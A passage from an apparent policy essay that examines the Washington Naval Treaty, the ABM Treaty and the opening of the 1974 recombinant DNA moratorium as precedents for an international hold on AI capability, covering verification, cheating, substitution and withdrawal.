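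Weight was much harder to check. An observer can estimate a ship's weight from the volume of water it displaces, since 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton. For a cruiser 600 feet long and 60 feet wide, whose outline at the waterline fills 70% of that rectangle, each extra foot of draft represents 600 × 60 × 0.7 ÷ 35, or 720 tons. If the ship were 1,000 tons over the limit, it would sit only about 17 inches too deep. A large cruiser could carry 2,000 tons or more of fuel, which standard displacement excluded, so an outsider who did not know how full the tanks were could not detect the excess.

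The treaty's quantitative limits were fairly easy to verify, but standard displacement, one of its main qualitative limits, was not. Displacement was also a proxy for fighting power, and designers soon found ways to get more fighting power out of each ton. Britain's two new battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, had water-filled compartments to absorb torpedo blasts. This water did not count towards the 35,000-ton limit because the boilers could use it as a reserve.

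### The end of battleship building

The powers scrapped their ships as agreed. The United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total at over 1.6 million tons, nearly as much as the combined capital-ship allowance of all five powers. The rules made scrapping hard to reverse. A navy had six months to remove a ship's guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, along with either its side armour or its main engines, and eighteen months in all to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. In November 1924 the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington*, which had been afloat for three years.

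Britain began the two battleships the treaty allowed it at the end of 1922. None of the three leading navies began another while the treaty was in force. Britain started its next two on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired.

American naval spending also fell, from about $650 million in fiscal year 1921 to about $333 million in fiscal year 1923, which ended before the treaty took effect. Some of this drop came because the United States stopped work on ships it had agreed to scrap, but some of it had started before the conference met.

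Costlow argues that the treaty mostly confirmed decisions governments had already made. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to plan for no great war for ten years. Congress wanted to balance the budget. Katō Tomosaburō said there was "no chance" of building the sixteen-ship fleet he had designed, and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he could.

This evidence shows that the three governments wanted to stop, but not that any of them would have stopped alone. In 1921 all three were still building or preparing to build, and Japan's naval leaders expected the race to get worse if the conference failed. The governments were in the position of Jervis's stag hunters, and signing gave each an assurance that the others would stop too.

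Costlow's argument also works better for 1922 than for later years. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations in 1933, and by then its navy wanted a much larger fleet. Japan still started no battleships until the treaty expired. The treaty probably had more effect in those years than at the start, when nearly everyone wanted to save money.

### Cruisers and carriers

The treaty ended the naval arms race only for capital ships, although Hughes told the conference that it "absolutely ends" the race in naval armaments. He had also tried to limit smaller warships by the same ratio, but Britain wanted 450,000 tons of cruisers to protect its empire and offered the Americans 300,000 and Japan 250,000. The negotiators couldn't agree on totals, so they accepted a British suggestion to cap each cruiser at 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. Britain chose these figures to keep a class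 of large cruisers it was already building.

Navies soon treated the treaty's cruiser limit of 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns as a target, because no admiral wanted a smaller ship than his rivals were going to build. Britain built the most at first, and in the years after the conference it began almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Congress authorised eight of the large cruisers but at first funded only two. Japan took the lead in design. Its heavy cruisers were faster and more heavily armed than the American ones, and its navy intended them as substitutes for battleships. This is a clear case of substitution, and it happened in the class where the treaty limited the size and guns of each ship but not how many a navy could build.

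But the cruiser race was much smaller than the race it replaced. When the three leading powers capped their heavy cruisers in 1930, they allowed themselves a combined 435,200 tons, about a quarter of the capital-ship tonnage they had given up under the Washington treaty. The comparison is rough, because they might never have finished all the battleships they had planned, but it suggests that most of the effort the treaty stopped did not move into heavy cruisers.

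The treaty itself encouraged the shift to carriers. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan turned two capital-ship hulls into *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The American ships exceeded even the special 33,000-ton limit, so the US Navy claimed the extra 3,000 tons that the treaty allowed for protecting existing ships against aircraft and submarines, although these two were new.

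The treaty also capped total carrier tonnage, so "race" is too strong a word for what followed. Its main effect was to give two navies large carriers early, when few admirals expected carriers to matter as much as battleships. The negotiators had described the carriers of 1921 as experimental and let navies replace them at any age. They put their tightest controls on battleships, the dominant weapon of the time, and left more room for carriers, which would help displace them. Nobody at Washington could have been sure that this would happen, and anyone drafting a limit on a fast-changing technology faces the same uncertainty.

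With no forward bases and little money from Congress, American officers used what the treaty allowed to develop long-range submarines, carrier aviation and new ways of fighting across the Pacific. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, the restrictions left them better prepared for the war with Japan. For the world as a whole the result was mixed, because an arms limit that stimulates innovation in areas it doesn't cover may not make anyone safer.

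### Geneva and London

In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge tried to extend the Washington ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed away from the conference at Geneva, and Britain, the United States and Japan failed to agree. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, many of them small, to guard its trade routes. The United States had fewer bases and wanted fewer but larger ships. Ford (2021) points out in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* that both positions came partly from worry about Japan, so a concern that Britain and the United States shared helped to prevent an agreement. No head of government had staked much on the conference, and none intervened to save it.

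By 1930 the Depression had made savings urgent, and the leaders of all three governments wanted a success. The London Naval Treaty of that year extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936 and limited the ships that the Washington treaty had left uncapped.

| Tonnage allowed in 1930 | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
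| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

The table shows how the negotiators got round the deadlock. Japan's navy wanted 70% of American strength in all these smaller warships combined and came within a quarter of a percentage point of it. It got only 60% in heavy cruisers, the ships it cared about most, but the Americans agreed not to finish their last ones until 1938. Japan would therefore still have 72.2% of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935 and would fall to about 60% only later.

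The 1930 treaty also closed a loophole. The Washington treaty had defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan had designed *Ryūjō* to be smaller and not count toward its carrier total. The new treaty counted carriers of any size, and its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, sets a separate gun limit for the small ones. The power to amend worked well on points like this, because the parties met, saw what designers had done and changed the rule.

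The London treaty did lasting damage in Tokyo. The chief of the naval staff, Katō Kanji, had attended the Washington conference as an adviser and wept when Japan accepted the 60% ratio. He tried to get the Emperor to block the London treaty. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the navy then claimed that the government had violated the Emperor's supreme command of the armed forces by signing it. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi won ratification, but six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died of his wounds the following year. Katō's faction then drove the treaty's supporters out of the navy's senior posts.

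The last treaty of the series, signed in London in March 1936 by the United States, Britain and France, dropped the ratios. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the gun limit to fourteen inches, provided the other Washington powers accepted the lower gun limit by April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit returned to sixteen inches. An "escalator clause" allowed the parties to exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so. In 1938, when Japan would not disclose what it was building, they raised the maximum to 45,000 tons. The clause let the remaining parties keep a common limit without having to let an outsider outbuild them, but how quickly they could use it depended on how quickly they could find out what the outsider was doing. Japan had already begun *Yamato* in November 1937, with guns of about eighteen inches and a standard displacement of more than 60,000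 tons.

### Overweight ships

Several parties broke the rules before the treaty ended. Italy's first heavy cruisers were slightly over the 10,000-ton limit, and its next class, begun at the end of the 1920s, exceeded 11,000 tons. Japan's *Myōkō*-class cruisers were roughly a tenth over the limit. The Italian battleships of the mid-1930s displaced more than 40,000 tons, but Italy reported them as within the 35,000-ton limit. France openly exceeded its allowance for new battleships in 1935, arguing that Britain had already undermined the system by making a naval agreement with Germany.

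Some of the excess may have been accidental, since designers often misjudged a ship's final weight, but the Italian misreporting was deliberate. The gain was small for most of the time the treaty was in force. An extra thousand tons gave a cruiser somewhat thicker armour or more speed, but it still could not fight a battleship. The other powers could have tolerated cheating on this scale even if they had known its full extent.

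Japan also prepared for the end of the limits. It built the *Mogami* class with 6.1-inch guns, so the ships counted against the more generous tonnage limit for light cruisers. Inspectors who checked the guns in 1936 would have found no violation. In 1939 and 1940, no longer bound by any treaty, the Japanese navy replaced the 6.1-inch guns with eight-inch ones and gained four more heavy cruisers. This greatly shortened breakout time, because changing the guns took months, while building a new cruiser would have taken years.

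### Why Japan left

Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the treaty, two days before the deadline for doing so at the earliest permitted date. It remained a party for two more years. At the second London conference, its delegates asked for equality with Britain and the United States, which they called a "common upper limit", and walked out on 15 January 1936 when they did not get it. A Japanese spokesman, quoted that month in Papers Past's *Naval Policy*, called the Washington ratio unfair and said that Japan did not want a building race.

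Japanese opposition to the ratio began long before Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace strong and growing opposition through the 1920s, when the treaty looked secure from outside. Many officers regarded the 60% ratio as dangerous and humiliating. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, the ratios had become a measure of national status by the 1930s, so Japan could not accept less than equality, and Britain and the United States would not grant it.

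Japan could expect to do worse without a ratio, so its unfavorable one doesn't fully explain its decision to withdraw. Katō Tomosaburō understood that the treaty held the Americans back more than Japan, because the United States had far more industry to build with. He died in 1923, and no one of equal standing took up the argument inside the navy. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, holds that the navy had good strategic reasons to oppose the treaty by the mid-1930s, and blames the political system for letting the navy impose its view on the government. Perkovich's warning about leaders who lose more at home by compromising than they gain abroad fits Japan well after the shooting of Hamaguchi.

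By the mid-1930s, one of the main reasons for the treaty had also gone. In 1921 governments had believed that cutting arms spending would help their economies recover, but they had since found that borrowing to build warships could revive an economy.

Japan left the treaty openly, by the procedure the treaty set out, because it rejected a limit that gave it third place. Cheating played little part. Japan was not reacting to violations by others, and the other powers did not end the treaty over Japan's overweight cruisers. China might also reject a hold on AI that fixed it in second place.

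### Whether it penalised those who kept it

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has used the treaty to warn against a binding AI agreement with China. Its article *AI Dialogue with China* accepts that the treaty seemed to work for about a decade. But when Japan left, the other parties had organised their navies around limits it no longer recognised. The article blames the difficulty of verifying compliance and how little a country lost by defecting, and concludes that the treaty merely shifted the competition in favour of the party willing to leave.

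The article's point about verification doesn't fit the Washington Treaty. Japan announced its exit two years in advance, and better inspection would not have changed its mind. The article describes the exit as formal and contrasts it with the secret Soviet programme under the Biological Weapons Convention. It also says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which implies that tonnage was comparatively easy to check. The treaties bound Japan until the end of 1936, so the article is also wrong that Japan began unrestricted construction in 1934.

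The claim that the treaty put the members who obeyed it at a disadvantage has more support. Costlow argues that Britain and the United States kept hoping to extend the limits when they should have been rearming. Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next treaty might require it to scrap, and the US Navy stayed below its treaty allowance for years. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper warned that American naval strength would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. Slow rearmament had thus given Japan a reason to attack soon.

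The treaty allowed the ships that Congress refused to fund in the 1920s. From 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt built towards the treaty's limits, and in 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred ships. If Congress had done so in the 1920s, the US Navy would have been much stronger in 1936 and still within those limits. The treaty's freeze on fortifying Pacific bases was a real constraint, and the American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed it for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. But Congress had not paid for the cruisers the treaty permitted, so it might not have paid for fortresses in the western Pacific either.

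R Street's warning is therefore strongest as a point about politics. Voters and legislators who believe a treaty has dealt with a danger may neglect precautions that the treaty still allows. The parties to a capability hold could make the same mistake if they treated the hold as a substitute for safety research or for the ability to respond if a rival withdrew.

### What a single case can show

The treaty shows that rival powers can halt the most important arms race of their day for more than a decade without inspectors. It had most of the features that theory recommends. Battleships were visible and slow to build, small violations gained little, and the parties met to revise the rules. But it did not leave every party in a position it could tolerate, which theory also recommends, and Japan, the party with the grievance, ended it.

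That pattern fits the theory, but one case cannot isolate the cause, because the Depression, the war in China and the collapse of civilian control in Tokyo all came within the same few years. Katō Kanji would have had a weaker complaint if Japan had received 70% at Washington, but he might still have gone on to demand equality. Japan might also have accepted 60% for much longer under a government like that of 1922.

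## The ABM Treaty, 1972 to 2002

The ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited rockets and radars for shooting down nuclear missiles in flight, a technology that barely worked at the time. The Washington treaty, fifty years earlier, had limited a weapon that navies had been building for decades. The ABM Treaty let each side keep a small defence and continue its research, but barred both from defending their whole territory. It lasted nearly thirty years, more than twice as long as the Washington treaty. Finke considers it similar to an AI limit because both sides gave up a possible military advantage and restricted future technology as well as existing weapons.

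### Why the rivals gave up a defence

The argument against missile defence starts from the destructive power of nuclear weapons. In the Battle of Britain, London's defenders shot down about 8% of the attacking bombers on their best days. That was enough, because the same bombers had to keep returning. After ten raids at that loss rate, only 43% of the original force would be left. A nuclear missile needs to get through only once. If an attacker fires 1,000 warheads and the defence stops 95%, 50 still arrive, and each can destroy a city.

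Even a poor missile defence can alarm a rival that relies on the threat of retaliation to deter attack. The rival has to allow for the chance that the defence will work, so it builds more missiles to be sure that enough get through. A defence also works better against the few missiles that survive a first strike than against a full attack, so in a crisis each side might see an advantage in firing first. This is an unusual form of the security dilemma, because the weapon that causes the alarm is purely protective.

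President Lyndon Johnson put part of this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in a secret letter of January 1967. According to Perkovich, who quotes it, Johnson wrote that he was under pressure both to build defences and to greatly increase America's ability to penetrate Soviet ones, and that both countries would incur "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. The Soviet Union was already building a defence around Moscow, which was a significant reason the United States decided to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. Kosygin was unmoved when they met that June, and in September the United States announced a "thin" national defence, officially against China.

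Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was firmly convinced that missile defences should be limited when talks began in 1969. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) traces the negotiations through declassified American records. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. A year later the United States proposed that each side defend only its capital. Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, but the Soviet negotiators liked the idea, and the Americans spent the next year trying to withdraw the offer, at one point asking for four American sites to one Soviet site.

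The two sides came together partly because their missile defences performed poorly. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had scaled back its plans for Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. The American system, Safeguard, looked no better. In January 1971 two members of Kissinger's staff estimated that four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence would, against the worst threat they foresaw for 1979. The Senate had approved the first stage of Safeguard by a single vote in 1969, and Congress was very unlikely to pay for a nationwide system. In August 1971 Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the missile-defence sites he was still bargaining over.

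By June 1972 Kissinger was telling Congress that the treaty would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive missiles. The negotiators believed sincerely enough in the theory of a shared interest, but Kissinger seems to have adopted it after the alternatives failed.

### What each side could build

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 to 2. The first article of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) prohibited a defence of the national territory and "a base for such a defense". Most of the other rules blocked ways around that prohibition. Some of them came from notes that the delegations initialled on the day of the signing, reproduced in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972).

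| Rule | What it limited | Way round that it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Article III | 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each permitted site | Building a large defence at a lawful site |
| Article IV | 15 launchers in total at test ranges | Passing off a defence as a test |
| Article V | No development, testing or deployment of sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems | Expanding quickly beyond fixed sites |
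| Article V and Agreed Statement E | No multiple launches, rapid reloading or interceptors with several independently guided warheads | Getting more shots from 100 launchers |
| Article VI | No ABM capability for other missiles, launchers or radars | Upgrading air defences |
| Article IX | No transfer to other states or deployment abroad | Building on an ally's territory |

The treaty allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, at least 1,300 kilometres apart. The Soviet Union was already defending Moscow, and the United States was building a site to defend the missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, so each could add the type of site the other had. Neither wanted a second site, because Congress refused to pay for one at Washington and the Soviet Union had little interest in defending missiles. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to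 one site each.

A site of this size did not threaten either side's ability to retaliate. Even if every interceptor hit, ten missiles with ten warheads each would use up all 100. Congress voted to close Grand Forks almost as soon as the Army declared it fully operational in 1975. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow site and modernised it, which the treaty allowed.

The treaty's rules on radar mattered as much as its limits on launchers. A defence of that period needed large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many targets at once. These took years to build, whereas a government could add interceptors fairly quickly once the radars were in place. Both sides also needed such radars to warn of an attack, so a complete ban was impossible. The treaty required any new early-warning radar to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. There it could detect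 incoming missiles but was badly placed to guide a defence of the interior, and an attacker could easily destroy it.

The negotiators also limited most other phased-array radars. A radar's average emitted power in watts, multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, could not exceed three million. A radar with an antenna of 100 square metres could therefore emit at most 30,000 watts on average. The negotiators exempted radars for tracking objects in space and for checking compliance with treaties, and this exemption later caused trouble.

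Air defences raised a similar problem, because a good anti-aircraft missile might also hit an incoming warhead. The treaty prohibited testing such missiles "in an ABM mode". The United States said this would include firing one at a target that flew like a strategic missile, or to a height where no aircraft would be. Compliance therefore depended on how a country had tested a missile rather than on what the missile could do.

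Agreed Statement D dealt with technologies that did not yet exist. If either side created defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, the two governments would have to discuss and agree on limits for them. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted the treaty to cover every conceivable system, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed restrictions on future ones. Nixon chose a middle course. He sought to ban new kinds of mobile defence from the development stage onwards, but to ban only the deployment of new kinds of fixed, land-based defence, so that they could still be developed and tested.

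The treaty had no inspectors, so each side watched the other with satellites and other intelligence systems. Both promised not to interfere with the other's systems or deliberately conceal anything from them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this was a closed deal, which revealed nothing the other side could not already see. A Standing Consultative Commission of officials from both countries met to settle doubts about compliance, and the two governments reviewed the treaty every five years. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, and it had to say what those events were.

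### Why research stayed free

The treaty did not limit research. American negotiators took "development" in Article V to begin when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. Soviet negotiators accepted this in practice, but the two sides never wrote down an agreed definition.

Verification was one reason to restrict field tests rather than research. A satellite cannot show what engineers are doing with a laser inside a building, so a ban on research would have put the side that obeyed it at a disadvantage. Field tests are much harder to hide. A government has to send a target missile along a high arc, track it with a powerful radar and fire an interceptor at it, and its rival can follow the flights and record the signals. The treaty also confined tests of fixed defences to known ranges at White Sands in New Mexico, Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The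 Soviet delegation would not formally name Sary Shagan, but said that each side's own means of observation were enough to identify the ranges.

The other reason was that the Pentagon wanted to keep working on lasers. Ronald Spiers, a State Department official who favoured strict limits on mobile systems, advised leaving work on new fixed systems unrestricted so that the United States would not face a technical surprise. Nixon told his negotiators not to discuss future technologies in detail because he did not want to reveal American interest in them.

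The ABM Treaty made breakout slow. Each side could research missile defences freely in the laboratory, but would still need years of visible testing and radar construction to build a national defence. A similar stopping point between research and use is harder to find for AI, because a developer can train, test and run a new model inside the same data centre.

### The missiles the agreements left free

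Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the Interim Agreement on the same day. It froze each side's long-range missile launchers at the number in operation or under construction, and was to last five years. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads a missile could carry.

That omission mattered because multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, allow one missile to send warheads to several targets. A country that replaced single-warhead missiles with missiles carrying three warheads each could triple its warheads without adding a launcher. Satellite photographs could show how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried.

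The United States had begun testing MIRVs in 1968 and was ahead of the Soviet Union. Some American agencies wanted to ban them, but Kissinger warned Nixon in 1969 that a ban would leave the country with too few warheads to retaliate after a Soviet first strike. Within a few years the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. The Soviet MIRVs endangered American missile silos, revived interest in defending the silos, and helped turn American opinion against arms control in the late 1970s. By about 1990 each superpower had more than 11,000 strategic warheads.

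The Interim Agreement limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, and both governments put more warheads on each missile. This was the opposite of the substitution in the cruiser race after 1922, when the size of each ship was limited and navies built more ships.

The growth in warheads also counts against one of the main arguments for the ABM Treaty, that limiting defences would reduce the pressure to build more offensive weapons. American officials had justified MIRVs partly as a way to get through Soviet defences. The treaty kept those defences small, but both sides still deployed MIRVs in large numbers.

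Supporters of the treaty reply that the build-up would have been larger without it. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, recalled in 1985 that in the 1960s the government had considered expanding to 40,000 or 50,000 warheads to overcome Soviet defences. Planning figures like this are weak evidence of what a government would have paid for. The National Security Archive, the research institute that published the declassified records, concludes more cautiously that the treaty prevented a race in defences and may have slightly reduced the intensity of the offensive one.

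### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The treaty caused few disputes in its first decade. The Consultative Commission agreed on procedures for dismantling equipment, and in 1978 it clarified what counted as testing in an ABM mode. The documents listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* show a later change in relations. The reviews of 1977 and 1982 each ended with a joint communiqué, but in 1988 the two governments issued separate statements.

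The main dispute was over a large phased-array radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The United States announced in the summer of 1983 that it had detected the radar under construction. The treaty did not allow early-warning radars at that location, but the Soviet government said this one was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty exempted. The Reagan administration called it a violation, and the Soviet Union responded with its own accusations. These had some basis, because the United States was installing new early-warning radars outside its own territory, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England.

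The rule on location worked as intended, because satellites could expose a suspicious building long before it could be used. The exemption for space tracking worked less well, because it depended on the radar's purpose, which photographs could not establish. The Soviet Union used the exemption to defend the radar for years.

In September 1989 the Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar unconditionally, and it soon acknowledged the violation. The radar was poorly suited to guiding a missile defence, so the United States could wait six years without much danger. The correction also came under Mikhail Gorbachev, when relations were improving quickly and the dispute was holding up a treaty to reduce strategic weapons. The episode shows that the parties could repair a breach, but not that the Consultative Commission could have done so on its own.

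### Two readings of one treaty

The United States put the treaty under greater strain. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, studied lasers, particle beams and orbiting interceptors. Article V seemed to prohibit testing any of these weapons in space, but in October 1985 the administration announced that the article did not cover new technologies.

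Article II defines an ABM system as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, developed the broad reading, which treats that list as complete. Lasers are not on the list, so on this reading Article V does not bar testing them in orbit. *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, adds that the negotiators had discussed limits on advanced systems, so they must have expected governments to develop them and meant to permit it.

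On the narrow reading, the list only gives examples from 1972, and any system that serves as a missile defence counts as one. Article V then covers every mobile system, whatever its technology. Agreed Statement D refers to fixed, land-based systems, which governments could develop and test but not deploy without further agreement.

The records Burr collected support the narrow reading. In November 1971 a Soviet negotiator objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited something unknown. In December an American, Raymond Garthoff, suggested the words "currently consisting of", noting that they would keep the definition from being confined to familiar components. Some members of the Soviet delegation were still resisting in January, but by late that month Garthoff's Soviet counterpart said that Moscow accepted the American position entirely, provided that it went into a joint statement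 and not the treaty itself. These records are mostly American notes, but the Soviet government took the same view in public before the dispute began, when the chief of the Soviet General Staff wrote in June 1985 that the ban on testing in space applied to lasers and beam weapons.

The broad reading had little practical effect. The administration called it fully justified but agreed to observe the narrow one for the time being, and in 1987 Congress restricted SDI tests to those that complied with the narrow reading. Most lawyers thought even the broad reading prohibited testing the orbiting rockets that SDI planned to deploy first, because the rockets were interceptors. The Clinton administration later restored the narrow reading as official policy.

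The treaty still constrained the programme. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* describes SDI's work under the narrow reading as mainly designs, laboratory tests and field tests at fixed sites on land. It complains that several important projects needed long planning, which could begin only if the government adopted the broad reading. Congress, not the Soviet Union, did most to enforce the limit in these years. A future hold on AI might also depend on whether a legislature or court will stop its own government from reading the terms too loosely.

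### Drawing a line by speed

After the Cold War, both governments wanted better theatre defences, which protect against shorter-range missiles. The treaty did not limit these defences, except that Article VI prohibited giving them any ability to stop strategic missiles. But it did not define which missiles counted as strategic.

In September 1997, according to the Acronym Institute, officials from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed one agreed statement on slower theatre systems and another on faster ones. Interceptors with speeds up to three kilometres per second were lawful if tested only against targets with a range of up to 3,500 kilometres and a speed of up to five kilometres per second. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, but meeting them was not enough to make an interceptor lawful. The parties also banned theatre interceptors in space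 and agreed to exchange information about their plans every year.

The numbers have a basis in physics, because a missile has to travel faster to go farther. A missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres reaches about five kilometres per second, while an intercontinental missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres reaches about seven. An interceptor that can hit the slower missile may well miss the faster one. Other countries can also measure a target's speed during a test.

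Speed was still only a proxy for capability. Tests do not show everything a system can do, so a fast interceptor with a good radar might stop strategic missiles even if it had never been tested against them. The governments had taken about four years to agree on the statements, which never took effect because President Bill Clinton did not submit them to the Senate.

### The American withdrawal

By then many American politicians wanted a national defence against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea. In January 2000 the Clinton administration drafted treaty changes that would have allowed one, but Russia did not agree. President George W. Bush took office a year later and, unlike Reagan, did not claim that his plans complied with the treaty. The Pentagon wanted a test site at Fort Greely in Alaska with five interceptor silos that could also serve as an emergency defence. It also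 wanted to use radars in missile defence tests, which Article VI prohibited.

On 13 December 2001 Bush gave formal notice of withdrawal, which took effect on 13 June 2002, according to FAS. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* notes that builders broke ground on the Alaskan site a few days later. In a public statement quoted by Finke, Bush said the treaty hindered the government's ability to protect Americans from terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks".

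Like Japan in 1934, the United States withdrew from the treaty openly and by the agreed procedure, but it did so because of countries that had never been parties to it. An agreement between two rivals can lose its value to one of them when a third country acquires the weapon, even if both rivals have kept their promises. A hold on AI capability between the United States and China would face the same risk from any other country that approached the frontier.

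### What its end cost

The day after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have prohibited multiple warheads on land-based long-range missiles. The withdrawal therefore also ended the best chance to correct the failure in 1972 to limit multiple warheads.

The American withdrawal did not at first lead to the arms race that the treaty's supporters had predicted. In May 2002, before it took effect, Bush and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed a new treaty to reduce strategic warheads. A further agreement followed in 2010, and the reductions continued until 2018. The American missile defence also stayed small, with 44 long-range interceptors in place by the end of 2017. The ABM Treaty had allowed 100 at a single site, but it had banned defending the whole country, which was the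 purpose of these interceptors.

The longer-term damage is harder to judge. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a manoeuvring glider, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. Perkovich expects China to describe its growing arsenal partly as a response to American missile defences, and says the withdrawal led many countries to doubt whether the United States is a reliable partner. But Russia and China also had other reasons to build weapons, including American conventional forces, and both had an interest in blaming the United States. It is therefore uncertain how much the treaty's end contributed to the later build-up, though the loss of START II is well established.

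### Shared interest or immature technology

There are two main explanations for why the treaty lasted so long. The first is that both governments understood that a race to build missile defences would be expensive and make neither safer, and the treaty gave each the assurance it needed to stay out of one. The second is that missile defence did not work, so the treaty banned something neither government would have built.

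If the ABM Treaty lasted only because missile defences were useless, it offers little support for holding AI capability, since advanced AI already works and earns a great deal of money. The treaty is a much better precedent if it restrained governments that would otherwise have built national defences.

The explanations overlap, since poor performance was one reason a race would have been wasteful. Evidence from the 1970s strongly supports the second explanation. The Soviet Union had reduced its plans before the treaty, and the United States closed its only lawful site within months of opening it. In 1990 the planners of the first stage of SDI still aimed to stop only 40% of the first wave of a Soviet attack.

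Poor performance cannot fully explain why so few ABM launchers were built, however, because governments do buy defences that work badly. No treaty limited defences against bombers, and the Soviet Union built more than 9,000 launchers for anti-aircraft missiles, although the US Air Force was confident that its bombers could get through. American intelligence reportedly predicted in 1972 that, without a treaty, the Soviet Union would have 8,000 to 10,000 ABM launchers by 1980, but under the treaty it kept to about 100.

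Technology alone does not explain the American record either. Reagan turned against the treaty in 1983, and Bush decided to leave it in 2001, before either had a defence that could stop a large attack. By 2001, the United States wanted to defend against a different threat, and Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. This favours an explanation based on interests, but suggests that the shared interest was narrower than the treaty's unlimited duration implied.

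Since 2002, neither country has built a defence that could stop the other's full arsenal. This could be because they still saw a race as pointless or because they still could not make the technology work, so it does not favour either explanation.

Soviet archives could provide a better test. In the early 1970s Soviet engineers developed radars they could have deployed faster and more cheaply than those around Moscow. Records of the General Staff and the defence budget might show whether planners proposed a national system using these radars, how well they expected it to work, and why the leadership did not build it. If the planners gave up because they thought the system would fail, the treaty probably restrained very little. If they expected it to work and the leadership refused because it thought the Americans would respond or leave the treaty, that would be strong evidence that the treaty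 held the Soviet Union back.

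## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the rules that replaced it

The ABM Treaty did not restrict research, partly because neither superpower could see inside the other's laboratories. In 1974 a group of American biologists did try to restrict research, asking colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA. No government ordered the halt and nobody inspected laboratories to enforce it, but historians know of no laboratory that broke it in the seven months before scientists met to write safety rules.

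### Gene splicing and its feared dangers

Stanley Cohen explains in *The Manipulation of Genes* that natural barriers normally stop unrelated organisms from exchanging genes. In the early 1970s, he and other biologists found a way around them. Certain enzymes cut DNA so that the cut ends stick to other DNA cut in the same way. A researcher can therefore join a frog gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. Once a bacterium takes up the plasmid, its descendants inherit the frog gene.

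The first alarm about recombinant DNA came before anyone had made it. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, urged Berg to stop the experiment because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer-causing gene. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the project.

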